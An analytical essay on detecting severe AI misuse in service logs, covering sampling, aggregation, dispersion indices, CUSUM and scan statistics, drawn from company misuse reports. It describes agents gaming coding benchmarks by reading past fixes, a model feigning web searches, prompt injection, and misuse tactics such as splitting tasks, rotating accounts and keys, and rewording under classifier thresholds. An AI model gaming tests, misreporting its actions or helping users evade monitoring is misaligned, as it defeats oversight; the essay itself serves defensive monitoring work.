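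Regular sampling preserved the distribution of wind speeds, but it is worse than random sampling at catching this burst. If the service keeps one ten-minute block of exchanges every three hours, it has an 11% chance of catching any of the burst, the same chance that a three-hourly wind reading had of catching the gale. A random sample of the same size, one exchange in 18, would include at least one of the 40 exchanges in the burst about 90% of the time, because it can include exchanges from any minute of the day.

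The random sample typically contains two or three scattered exchanges from the burst. The block, when it hits the burst, contains 20 in sequence, which would help an investigator far more. But scaling the block up to the whole day would give a misleading estimate of 360 severe exchanges, because the block covers an eighteenth of the day.

Network engineers have seen sampling break up sequences in this way. Internet traffic travels in packets, and the packets of one connection form a flow. *Revisiting the Issues On Netflow Sample and Export Performance* (2007) compares full records with records that keep packets only at regular intervals. Sampling barely changed the distribution of packet sizes, but more than 90% of the flows in the sampled record had only one packet, and many short flows were missing.

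### Classifying before summarising

The exceedance count is possible only because the classifier scored all 10 million exchanges before they were aggregated. Sampling also works much better after scoring. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that plain random sampling gave Pinterest too few violations for stable daily estimates. The company now gives posts with high risk scores a better chance of selection, has a language model label the selected posts, and weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection so that oversampling risky posts does not inflate the estimate. If the example service drew 100,000 exchanges with chances proportional to their severity scores, it could expect about 19 of the 40, compared with 0.4 in a plain sample of the same size. Even an exchange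 that the classifier has underrated keeps some chance of selection, while an exceedance count omits any exchange that scores below the threshold.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes the same order in a filter for AI agents. The filter records its decision, the agent's identifier and the policy version for every interaction. The routine metrics contain identifiers and aggregates but no prompts or responses. Operators can use them to count what the filter blocked, but they cannot learn from the block rates how often it was wrong, because that requires examples with known correct labels.

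The weakness of classifying first is that somebody has to define the harm in advance. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which AI agents repair known software bugs. Some agents ran a command that lists a project's past changes and found the official repair there. When the researchers showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, it labelled the command "a routine investigation step". It flagged the problem only after they gave it a report describing it. A monitoring system that used this judge and stored only daily totals of suspicious actions would not have counted these actions, and nobody could have corrected the totals later.

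To find such behaviour, Zhong and colleagues compare individual actions across models and look for clusters that are unusually common in one model. The telltale command made up 79 of one model's 4,006 actions. On another coding test, Commit0, the method revealed a previously unknown loophole of the same kind. After the maintainers closed it, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. These were test runs rather than customers' logs, but they suggest that adding entries together loses more information than shortening them. The researchers had a language model condense each action before the comparison. On SWE-bench, a reviewer then reached the first confirmed case after about three actions, compared with 31 without the condensed versions.

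A classifier can also miss a harm that it has a category for. One of Ash's users had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not flag the messages because they never mentioned self-harm explicitly. A count of the classifier's detections would omit these messages, and only someone who had read the earlier conversation could understand why they mattered.

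If a log keeps the text of conversations, harms discovered later can still be counted. An automated audit of ChatGPT conversations found "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Because the conversations had been kept, Williams and colleagues could write a grader for it and measure its rate across several releases, rather than only from the time of its discovery. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 35.2 per 100,000 replies, 21 times what their simulation had predicted.

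Software engineers also have to choose which records to keep when they trace faults that affect very few requests. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) argues that catching such faults requires tracing every request, and proposes a system that does this but waits for a symptom before selecting which traces to collect. This suits crashes, which are noticed quickly. But the first symptom of severe misuse may be a police inquiry months later, long after a typical log has been deleted.

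### What researchers have measured on real AI logs

No published study appears to have taken severity scores from a real AI service, averaged them over hours or days, and measured what disappeared. The closest work concerns the volume of requests. In *DualScale*, Basit, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed seven days of requests to AI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They calculated the request rate in windows of different lengths. The ratio of the variance of these rates to their mean was 1.4 for windows of a tenth of a second and about 0.7 for windows of 1,000 to 10,000 seconds.

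About half the variance therefore remained when the window was made at least 10,000 times longer. Almost none would have remained if neighbouring windows had been independent. Like wind speed, request volume has strong slow cycles, which Basit and colleagues attribute to daily patterns of use.

Requests also arrive in brief surges. In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.48 billion requests to a commercial service that offers dozens of models. The busiest 5% of seconds carried about 9.5% to 18% of an hour's requests, depending on the type of model and the time of day. They criticise earlier work that fitted a single pattern to each 20-minute window, because it overlooks these bursts. Their records contain times, models and token counts but no content, so they cannot show whether harmful requests cluster more or less than the rest.

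Outsiders would struggle to fill the gap with public data. *RAW* (2026) explains that LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public set of chatbot conversations, includes moderation scores but no timestamps or user identifiers, so nobody can sort its conversations by hour or account. WildChat has timestamps and a scrambled form of each user's internet address, but its largest public release, which covers conversations up to July 2025, contains only those that no filter flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). Researchers can therefore get many of the severe conversations from these datasets but not their times, while the companies have both.

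### How far the wind comparison holds

The comparison with wind speeds holds well for mean severity scores. Averaging narrows the spread of both, because the formula for the variance of a block average applies to any quantity.

Jensen's inequality applies here too, and the error could be far larger than for wind. Suppose harm grew with the square of the severity score. The average squared score on a normal day is the squared mean plus the variance, 0.0004 + 0.0025 = 0.0029. Squaring the daily mean gives only 0.0004, less than a seventh of that. If harm grew with the cube of the score, as wind power does with speed, cubing the daily mean would give less than 2% of the true average, whatever the exact distribution of the scores, compared with 52% for a typical wind record. The error is larger because the example scores have a standard deviation of two and a half times their mean, while wind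 speeds have one of about half their mean.

Nobody knows how harm varies with severity score, though. Engineers can look up how much power a turbine produces at each wind speed, but no such table exists for severity scores, and an exchange that scores 0.9 need not be twice as harmful as one that scores 0.45. If harm levelled off at high scores, as a turbine's output does at high wind speeds, the error from averaging would be smaller and could even change direction.

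The advice in *Mind the (spectral) gap* to prefer instantaneous values to averages does not carry over to monitoring for severe misuse. In an estimate of wind energy, the gales that instantaneous readings catch make up for those they miss. A safety team needs to find the particular exchanges and whoever sent them, so counting one attempt to build a weapon 18 times does not make up for missing another. Readings at intervals would still be enough for a company that only wanted the general distribution of scores.

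Another weakness is that severity scores, unlike wind speeds, don't have a fixed meaning. A score of 0.9 depends on the classifier's version and the company's current policy, so retraining the classifier could double the exceedance count overnight without any change in what people do.

Unlike wind, users can also react to how they are measured. A user who learned that a service keeps the same ten minutes of every three hours could work in the other 170, and one who learned the threshold could reword a request until it scored just below it, at 0.89. Keeping a random sample of exchanges would defeat the first tactic but not the second.

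## How severe misuse clusters in time and across accounts

In the example, one account sends all 40 severe exchanges within 20 minutes. If severe misuse instead came at a low, steady rate from unconnected people, a daily count would lose very little, because there would be no burst to hide. AI companies' reports on the misuse they have caught give some idea of which pattern is closer to what happens. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

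### Telling a cluster from chance

Even a steady trickle looks uneven on a chart. The standard model for one is the Poisson process, in which events happen independently of each other and at a constant rate. If a bin contains λ events on average, the probability that it contains exactly k is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Events roughly follow this pattern when many unconnected people each cause them rarely.

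The example service's 24 high scores on a normal day average one an hour. The formula gives a 37% chance that a particular hour contains none, 37% for one, 18% for two and 8% for three or more. An analyst should therefore expect a normal day to include about nine hours with no high scores and about two hours with three or more.

The index of dispersion helps separate chance unevenness from real clustering. It is the variance of the counts per bin divided by their mean, and for a Poisson process it equals 1. Suppose that on one day nine hours contain no high scores, nine contain one, four contain two, one contains three and one contains four. The mean is 1, so the variance and the index are both 1.08. If a burst of 40 high-scoring exchanges is added to an hour that had one, the mean rises to 2.7, the variance to 65 and the index to 24. If 40 unconnected people had sent those exchanges at random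 times instead, the index would have stayed near 1. With 24 hourly counts, the index for a Poisson process falls between roughly 0.5 and 1.6 on 95% of days.

The index also equals the average batch size, averaged over exchanges, if batches of related exchanges arrive independently and each batch fits inside one bin. On the day of the burst, 24 exchanges are in batches of one and the other 40 are in a single batch, so the average is (24 × 1 + 40 × 40)/64, or about 25.

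The index can exceed 1 even when events are unrelated, if their rate changes over time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of accounts that were active mostly during business hours in mainland China. If high scores arrived at 1.5 an hour for half the day and 0.5 an hour for the other half, the hourly index would be about 1.25 without any bursts. The index falls below 1 when events are more regular than chance would make them. One espionage group in Anthropic's report had 13 AI agents collecting material from websites on a schedule. A job that runs exactly once an hour has an index of zero, which is also suspicious.

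### Campaigns that run for weeks or months

The largest operation that Anthropic describes was an attempt at distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic does not allow outsiders to copy Claude in this way. Operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, made over 151 million exchanges with Claude from May to July 2026. These exchanges were frequent, averaging about 1.6 million a day. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

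Such a campaign would raise the example service's traffic, usually 10 million exchanges a day, by 16% on an average day and by almost 30% at the peak. Anyone looking at daily totals would notice. On a service with billions of exchanges a day, the campaign might not show up in the overall total, but it would show up in a daily count of suspected copying.

The campaign also shows a weakness of the index of dispersion, which is that it grows with volume. Doubling every daily count doubles the index but leaves the shape of the chart unchanged. If the peak day fell within those three months, it alone would push the index for daily counts above 10,000. Yet that day had less than twice the average traffic, so a chart would look more like a steady stream than a burst.

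Traffic per account differed much more between campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign averaged up to 860 exchanges per account in a day. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. Xiaomi's campaign averaged about 13, which an ordinary user could easily send.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three developers used about 24,000 accounts and over 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's capabilities. DeepSeek, one of the three, coordinated the timing of traffic across its accounts, apparently to share the load and avoid detection. A reseller of access to Claude ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax,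 another of the three, redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which need not have changed the total number of requests that day. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* reports that Google also found copying, including a cluster of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

A campaign can be large without any single exchange looking harmful. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles, which sent about 2.36 million messages over two weeks in April 2026 and conversed with at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Its instructions to the model read like ordinary role-play, and Anthropic notes that neither the deception nor how the studio made money was visible in any single exchange. A classifier scoring these messages one at a time would probably have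 given most of them low scores, so the number of scores above a threshold might have stayed flat.

### Attacks completed in hours

Computer break-ins come closest to the burst in the example. Anthropic investigated several attackers it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, an attacker stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

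A different group found one method that worked against an AI company and repeated it, with small changes, against roughly thirty others in about four days. Success against the first target made the later attempts more likely, whereas a Poisson process assumes that events occur independently.

AI agents can also make bursts much shorter than a human could. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against roughly thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. At the peak, the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. At two requests per second, the 40 exchanges in the example would take 20 seconds.

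The espionage campaign, however, was a longer operation that contained bursts. The attackers worked through many targets, with people stepping in at only a few decision points, and Anthropic needed ten days to map the full operation. The attackers also broke the work into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude that it was helping a cybersecurity firm with defensive tests, so each request would have looked less serious than the whole campaign.

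Smaller criminal operations can have a similar structure. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a single operator whose extortion scheme may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. Each break-in could be a burst of activity, but the break-ins might look like separate incidents on a chart of the whole month.

### Work split into harmless-looking pieces

Weapons projects used far fewer accounts than the copying campaigns, and probably far fewer exchanges. A user in China, working through one account, drafted a specification for a system that aims and times weapons against incoming torpedoes. The same user produced a proposal of more than 200 pages and had Claude criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer. A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles divided the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. After a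 rocket test apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

Splitting the work also seems to make it easier to get help. An Iranian user built spyware through free accounts in 16 separate organisations, each with a single operator. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller pieces and spread them over later sessions. Each piece would presumably also get a lower severity score than the whole, so the project could stay below a threshold that a single openly malicious request would have crossed.

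Some users turn to a model only occasionally. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the wider effort had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts, but it appeared in OpenAI's logs mainly as one account's occasional requests for editing.

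The biological cases are harder to judge because the same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic describes five such cases, all involving people who accessed Claude from regions where the company does not offer it. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

One researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all on Anthropic's weaker models, because its classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Someone else had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. No classifier blocked it, since the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two more researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely without interference. One of these two co-wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and asked it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial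 toxin and viral proteins vague.

The remaining case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to change how well it spreads and evades the immune system. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Its developers had built a system that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Even a careful summary of Anthropic's log could therefore cover only part of the work.

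### Accounts and the people behind them

The most reliable link between the exchanges in each of these cases is a shared purpose, whether the work took three hours or three months. Severe misuse therefore seems to cluster more reliably by operator than by time. But a service's data identifies accounts, which often don't correspond one-to-one with operators.

In one case, freelancers in Russia were building software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. Eight of the group's nine accounts did only ordinary freelance work, so an average over all nine would have made the group look fairly harmless. The accounts were months old when the drone project began in mid-May 2026, so a check for new accounts would have missed them.

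The opposite problem arises when many people share an account. The grant application on orthopoxviruses came through a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer's hour of work would have been a small part of the account's traffic.

Attackers can also hide their requests in an honest customer's account. A French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties and media using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let software send requests to a model. The activist's tool rotated between keys so that the malicious requests blended in with the owners' requests. Counting by account would have attributed these attacks to the people whose keys were stolen.

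Spreading work over accounts does not take much skill. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) lists publicly available tools that register accounts automatically, pool them behind one address and mask each user's traffic pattern. In a much cruder operation, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news with a program that made 15 headlines at a time. The 1,500 or more headlines that Anthropic found therefore took at least 100 runs, or only three or four per account.

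### Whether the busiest users are the most dangerous

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) offers some evidence that the most dangerous users are not the most active, which would mean a service could not rely on ranking accounts by volume to find them. The paper examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It lists the attack techniques each user sought help with, using a standard catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK, and gives each user a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

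The median user sought help with 16 techniques. The number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with a user's risk score, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. The group behind the espionage campaign had the maximum score of 100 and used 30 techniques, while several low-risk users had more than 30. That group stood out because it had built software around the model to link the stages of an attack. Risk depended more on which techniques users asked about than on how many. The 54 users who sought help with moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users.

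The number of techniques a user employed does not measure how many exchanges they had, and the study does not show how each user's activity was spread over the hours of the day, so we cannot tell from it whether dangerous users work in bursts. But Guru and colleagues conclude that the highest-risk users are not always the most prolific, and Anthropic is changing its detection systems in response.

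The proportion of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of this increase may come from better detection. They included only accounts for which they had enough detail to identify techniques, so the 832 accounts are a minimum rather than an estimate of how many people misuse Claude for cyberattacks.

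### Which cases become public

The case reports are even more selective. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two. These numbers depend on how many investigations staff finish and choose to publish, so nobody can use them to estimate how common misuse is.

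Detection probably favours heavy users. If a classifier has a 1% chance of catching each exchange in a well-disguised project, independently of the others, someone who sends 1,000 exchanges will almost certainly trigger it at least once, while someone who sends ten has about a 10% chance. The choice of notable cases may have the opposite effect, since a company is more likely to write about one missile project than about a thousand routine scams. Outsiders cannot tell how far the two effects cancel.

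All five biological cases involved people evading Anthropic's regional restrictions, which gave the company a reason to act even when the research was ambiguous. It banned the two toxin researchers for breaking those restrictions. A scientist doing the same work from a permitted country might never have attracted attention.

Companies found some cases only because outsiders noticed them first. After a lead from Meta, OpenAI began investigating an account, probably from Russia, that was producing articles on African politics. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from a group of investigators who track the Wagner mercenary company. Neither company reports how many similar accounts it would have missed without such help, and neither could probably know.

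Companies also decide which kinds of misuse to look for. Anthropic argues that copied models lack its safeguards and could help people make weapons, but copying also threatens its business. That may be part of why its figures for copying are much more detailed than those for other misuse.

Even the length of a campaign is hard to interpret, because a company usually bans the accounts once it understands what they are doing, and the user might otherwise have continued for months. Bans also change the pattern of activity. After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, and the operator of the platform for life scientists was back within days. A quiet week in the log might therefore mean that an operation has ended or that its operator is setting up new accounts.

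## How the length of the bin and grouping by account affect detection

On a normal day the example service's classifier gives 24 exchanges a high score, so 40 more would stand out in an hourly or a daily count. The length of the bin matters much more with a noisier classifier. Suppose the service switches to one that wrongly flags about one in 4,200 harmless exchanges, or 2,400 a day. These false flags arrive independently, at an average of 100 an hour, and the classifier also flags all 40 exchanges in the burst.

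### The burst in hourly and daily counts

The hourly count of false flags has a standard deviation of √100, or 10, so 40 extra flags in one hour raise that count by 4 standard deviations. The daily count has a standard deviation of about 49, so the same 40 flags raise it by only 0.8 standard deviations.

Suppose the service raises an alarm whenever an hour contains 140 or more flags. By the Poisson formula, false flags alone reach 140 in about one hour in 10,900, or about 0.8 times a year. But they bring the daily total to 2,440 or more on 21% of days, or 77 times a year. To reduce that to 0.8 times a year, the service would have to raise its daily limit to about 2,541, and the day of the burst would then have only about a 2% chance of reaching the limit.

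The hourly limit is less reliable than one might expect from 4 standard deviations. A limit of 140 catches the burst only about half the time. For example, if the hour of the burst contains 95 false flags instead of 100, the total is 135 and there is no alarm. A limit of 130 catches the burst about 85% of the time but also causes 20 false alarms a year.

That lower limit is 3 standard deviations above the mean, the usual choice in industry. Schuh and Canham-Chervak (2014) use it for injuries in the US Army in *Statistical Process Control Charts for Public Health Monitoring*. They had one figure per quarter, so false alarms were rare. Testing more often produces more false alarms. In *Aberration Detection in R Illustrated by Danish Mortality Monitoring*, Höhle and Mazick tested weekly infant deaths in Denmark with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm each week, which gives a 28% chance of at least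 one over the 65 weeks they covered. They got one alarm, in January 2008, and found no event that explained it.

### A slow campaign needs a longer bin

Now suppose that, instead of one burst, someone adds 40 flagged exchanges a day, spread evenly around the clock, for 30 days. That is 1.7 extra flags an hour. The table shows how far each pattern raises the count, in standard deviations, if it falls entirely inside the bins:

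| Bin | Expected false flags | Standard deviation | 40 flags in 20 minutes | 40 flags a day for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 33 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 0.10 |
| Hour | 100 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| Day | 2,400 | 49 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 30 days | 72,000 | 268 | 0.15 | 4.5 |

The hourly count is nearly useless for detecting the slow campaign. With an alarm limit of 140, the chance of any alarm during the 30 days is about 12%, compared with 6% in an ordinary month. The monthly total shows the campaign clearly but would not show the burst. In a daily count, the first day of the campaign looks the same as the day of the burst.

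The pattern behind the table is simple. Suppose n extra flags arrive evenly over a time D, against a background of r false flags an hour, and the bin has length w. The rise in standard deviations is

n/√(rw) if the bin is longer than D, and (n/D) × √(w/r) if it is shorter.

The first expression falls as the bin gets longer and the second rises, so the extra flags are easiest to see when the bin is as long as the activity. Nobody knows in advance how long the activity will last, and companies have reported misuse lasting from hours to months.

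A service can count by the hour, the day and the month at once if it accepts the false alarms from all three. The monthly count is the hardest to set up. Schuh and Canham-Chervak advise using at least 20 to 25 past periods to establish what is normal, which means about two years of monthly totals. Retraining the classifier during that time would make the older totals useless for comparison.

All these figures also depend on false flags being independent. Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson process would, and Schuh and Canham-Chervak warn that limits that ignore this extra variation are too tight and produce many false signals. If the example's hourly count had an index of dispersion of 4, its standard deviation would be 20. The burst would then be only 2 standard deviations above the norm, and a limit of 140 would produce roughly 200 false alarms a year instead of 0.8.

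One reason not to use the shortest possible bins everywhere is that aggregating can remove noise and reduce the correlation between successive values. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023) make this point in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, but they also warn that too much aggregation loses information.

### Counting flags by account

The daily count becomes much more useful if the service keeps one for each account. Suppose the 10 million exchanges come from a million accounts that send ten each. Each account then averages 0.0024 false flags a day. About 2,400 accounts get one, and about three get two or more. Across the whole service, an account gets three or more in a day by chance only 0.8 times a year. A daily limit of three flags per account therefore produces as few false alarms as the hourly limit of 140, and the account behind the burst exceeds it with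 40 flags.

So a service could find this burst at the end of the day from a table of each account's daily total, without hourly data. The slow campaign is just as easy to find if it comes from one account, because its 40 flags a day pass the limit on the first day rather than after a month.

Grouping by account helps less as the operator spreads the flagged exchanges over more accounts. If 20 accounts send two each, none reaches the limit of three flags. The service could still notice that about 23 accounts had two or more flags that day instead of the usual three, but only if it counted them. If 40 accounts send one each, that signal disappears too, and the number of accounts with any flag rises only from about 2,400 to about 2,440, the same 0.8 standard deviations as in the plain daily total.

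Counting flags per account over a longer period makes it easier to detect an operator who keeps using the same accounts. If 40 accounts each send one flagged exchange a day for 30 days, each collects 30 flags, compared with an average of 0.07 by chance alone. A limit of five flags in 30 days would produce a false alarm about once in five years. To stay under that limit at the same volume, the operator would need at least 300 accounts, which the larger operations that companies have reported could manage.

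This calculation wrongly assumes that all accounts are alike. A business that sends 100,000 exchanges a day would get 24 false flags a day at the same error rate, so the limit has to depend on an account's traffic. False flags also tend to share a cause. A novelist who writes violent scenes could get several every day, while hardly anyone else gets one. Comparing each account with its own history would allow for the novelist's usual flags, but it wouldn't work for a new account, and it would give a patient attacker a reason to build up a history of borderline requests first.

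### Bursts that cross a boundary

Hourly bins begin on the hour, but a burst can begin at any time. A 20-minute burst that starts at a random moment crosses into the next hour one time in three. If it splits evenly, it adds 20 flags, or 2 standard deviations, to each hour, and the chance that either hour reaches 140 is only about 6%. Shorter bins split bursts more often. In the table, the burst raises a 20-minute count by 6.9 standard deviations, but only if it starts exactly when the bin does.

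A scan statistic avoids the problem by sliding a window of fixed length along the record and taking the highest count at any position, because some position always contains the entire burst. Wallenstein and Naus, in *Scan Statistics for Temporal Surveillance for Biologic Terrorism*, consider the method for the similar purpose of noticing an unusual cluster of illness that might come from an attack.

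Sliding the window effectively runs many more tests, so the limit has to be higher. The increase is small because neighbouring windows contain nearly the same flags. For about one false alarm a year, fixed 20-minute bins need a limit of 59 flags and a sliding 20-minute window needs about 63. The window that contains the burst has 73 flags on average and reaches 63 about 97% of the time. Fixed bins that split the burst in half reach 59 only about a third of the time.

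Scanning with a sliding window works only while the service still has the time of each flag. Someone with only hourly totals can add neighbouring hours together, but cannot find a 20-minute burst that straddles two of them. Someone also has to choose the window's length, and a scan for 20-minute bursts misses a slow campaign just as a 20-minute bin does.

### Adding up small excesses

Another way to catch the slow campaign is to carry evidence over from one bin to the next. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, does this with a running score. After each bin, the service updates the score by the rule

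Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − k)

Here Xₜ is the latest count, Sₜ₋₁ is the previous score, and k is a reference value between the normal count and the raised count the service wants to detect. The score rises by the difference when the count is above k and falls when the count is below it. The score never goes below zero, so a long quiet period cannot push it low enough to hide a later rise. The service raises an alarm when the score passes a limit, h.

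For a Poisson count, the best k for detecting a rise in the mean from λ₀ to λ₁ is (λ₁ − λ₀)/(ln λ₁ − ln λ₀). For a rise from 2,400 flags a day to 2,440, k is 2,420. If the score starts at zero and the next four days bring 2,430, 2,395, 2,470 and 2,455 flags, the score goes to 10, 0, 50 and 85. The count averages 20 below k on normal days, which usually keeps the score low, and 20 above k during the campaign, so the score tends to climb.

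With h set at 250, this chart would give a false alarm about every 16 months and detect the campaign after about 12 days on average. A daily limit of 2,541 has a similar rate of false alarms and a slightly less than even chance of detecting the campaign at all during its 30 days. The CUSUM does not help detect the burst, which adds about 20 to the score on one day and usually stops affecting it soon afterwards.

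*A comparison of CUSUM, EWMA, and temporal scan statistics* (2010) used simulated Poisson counts to compare CUSUM, scan statistics, and the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which gives older counts steadily less weight. The CUSUM and EWMA charts generally did better than the scan statistics. CUSUM was better for large increases that began later, and EWMA for small ones that began early.

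I would be careful about applying that ranking to misuse, because it depends on what kind of increase one expects.

Most research on these charts is about rates that rise and stay high, as might happen when a machine goes out of adjustment. For brief increases, Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall write that a simple limit on each value is usually the better choice. They also support the common advice to run a simple limit alongside a CUSUM or EWMA. For the example service, that would mean an hourly limit for bursts and a daily CUSUM for campaigns.

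CUSUM charts can also run separately for many small groups. In *Approaches to Syndromic Surveillance When Data Consist of Small Regional Counts*, Rogerson and Yamada kept one for each of 287 census tracts around Boston, using clinic visits for lower respiratory infections. A typical tract had about one case every nine days. Over 303 days, that made nearly 87,000 daily tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among them at 5%, they set the limits so high that a single chart would give a false alarm only once every 1.7 million days on average. In one tract, four cases in six days still set off an alarm, partly because the score had been rising slowly for months. A service that kept a chart for each of a million accounts would have to raise its limits in the same way.

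They then added the cases in each tract's immediate neighbours to its own and repeated the analysis, much as a safety team might pool accounts that seem to belong together. The number of tracts with an alarm rose from 58 to 173, but 15 of the original 58 no longer had one, presumably because quieter neighbours diluted the rise in cases. Infections had increased by about 10% across the region that year, and pooling is better suited to detecting such a widespread rise. Separate charts for each account would be better suited to detecting misuse confined to one of them.

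Rogerson and Yamada also let the expected count vary by month and between weekdays and weekends. An AI service would need to adjust at least for the time of day. If there were 150 false flags an hour by day and 50 at night, a fixed limit of 140 would trigger an alarm in about 80% of daytime hours. It would miss the burst at night, when the count would rise only to about 90. With a limit adjusted for the hour, the burst would be easier to detect at night than by day, because the nighttime count would be 5.7 standard deviations above its average.

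### How long detection takes

A count is not complete until its bin ends, and no choice of limit removes that delay. Zwetsloot, Mahmood and Woodall (2019), in *Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring*, recommend monitoring the time between events instead, because each event then supplies a new value as soon as it happens. They also argue for judging charts by the average time to a signal. Many studies instead report the number of points plotted before a signal, but two points take two hours on an hourly chart and two weeks on a weekly one.

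The CUSUM needs only a small change to work on these intervals. Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*, gives the rule as

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + k − Xᵢ)

Xᵢ is now the time since the previous event, so short intervals raise the score and long ones lower it. The standard choice of k for a rise in rate from μ₀ to μ₁ is (ln μ₁ − ln μ₀)/(μ₁ − μ₀). Bourke shows that other values can shorten the average delay by up to 10% when the rate changes after a long stable period.

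With the original, quieter classifier, high scores come once an hour on average. A chart designed to detect a doubling of that rate has a k of 0.693 hours, and with h at 7 hours it gives roughly one false alarm a year. In the burst, exchanges arrive every 30 seconds, so each one adds about 0.685 hours to the score. Even if the score starts at zero, it passes 7 about five and a half minutes after the burst begins, with 28 of the 40 exchanges still to come. With the noisier classifier, a chart designed for this burst and with the same false alarm rate would typically take about 13 minutes. An hourly count would usually reveal the burst only after it was over, and a daily count up to a day later.

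In *The Effect of Aggregating Data When Monitoring a Poisson Process*, Schuh, Woodall and Camelio (2013) studied this loss by simulating events at a constant rate that then increased. They compared a CUSUM on the intervals between events with CUSUMs on counts, using aggregation periods of different lengths. They let the charts run normally for some time before the increase, then measured the average time from the increase to the signal. They concluded that aggregation can delay detection significantly, and that in public health and safety the delay could lead to unnecessary injuries and deaths. Schuh's dissertation, *Occupational Safety Surveillance Using a Statistical Monitoring Approach* (2013), adds a case study of accident records from an industrial company and also supports less aggregation.

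If high scores in the example log doubled from one an hour to two and stayed there, the chart of intervals would signal after roughly 17 hours on average. A simple limit on the daily count, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 28 hours. Part of the difference comes from waiting until midnight for the daily count. The rest arises because the day on which the rate changes includes hours at the normal rate, so its count often stays below the limit.

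Combining several kinds of event in one chart can add a further delay. Zwetsloot, Mahmood and Woodall found that, with one exception, existing methods for doing this update the chart only after one event of every kind has occurred. If a service used such a method for fraud and biological weapons together, the chart would not reflect its frequent evidence of fraud until a rare biological flag arrived, a delay that separate charts avoid.

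### Flags that come before the harm is done

An alarm raised after an attacker has copied a hospital's records can help investigators but cannot prevent the theft. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures how often automated monitors raise a flag at the right moment within a single conversation. The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts in which an AI agent works for a user with tools such as email. In some, the user splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. In others, a web page or email that the agent reads contains hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. The rest are harmless conversations and cases in which the agent refuses.

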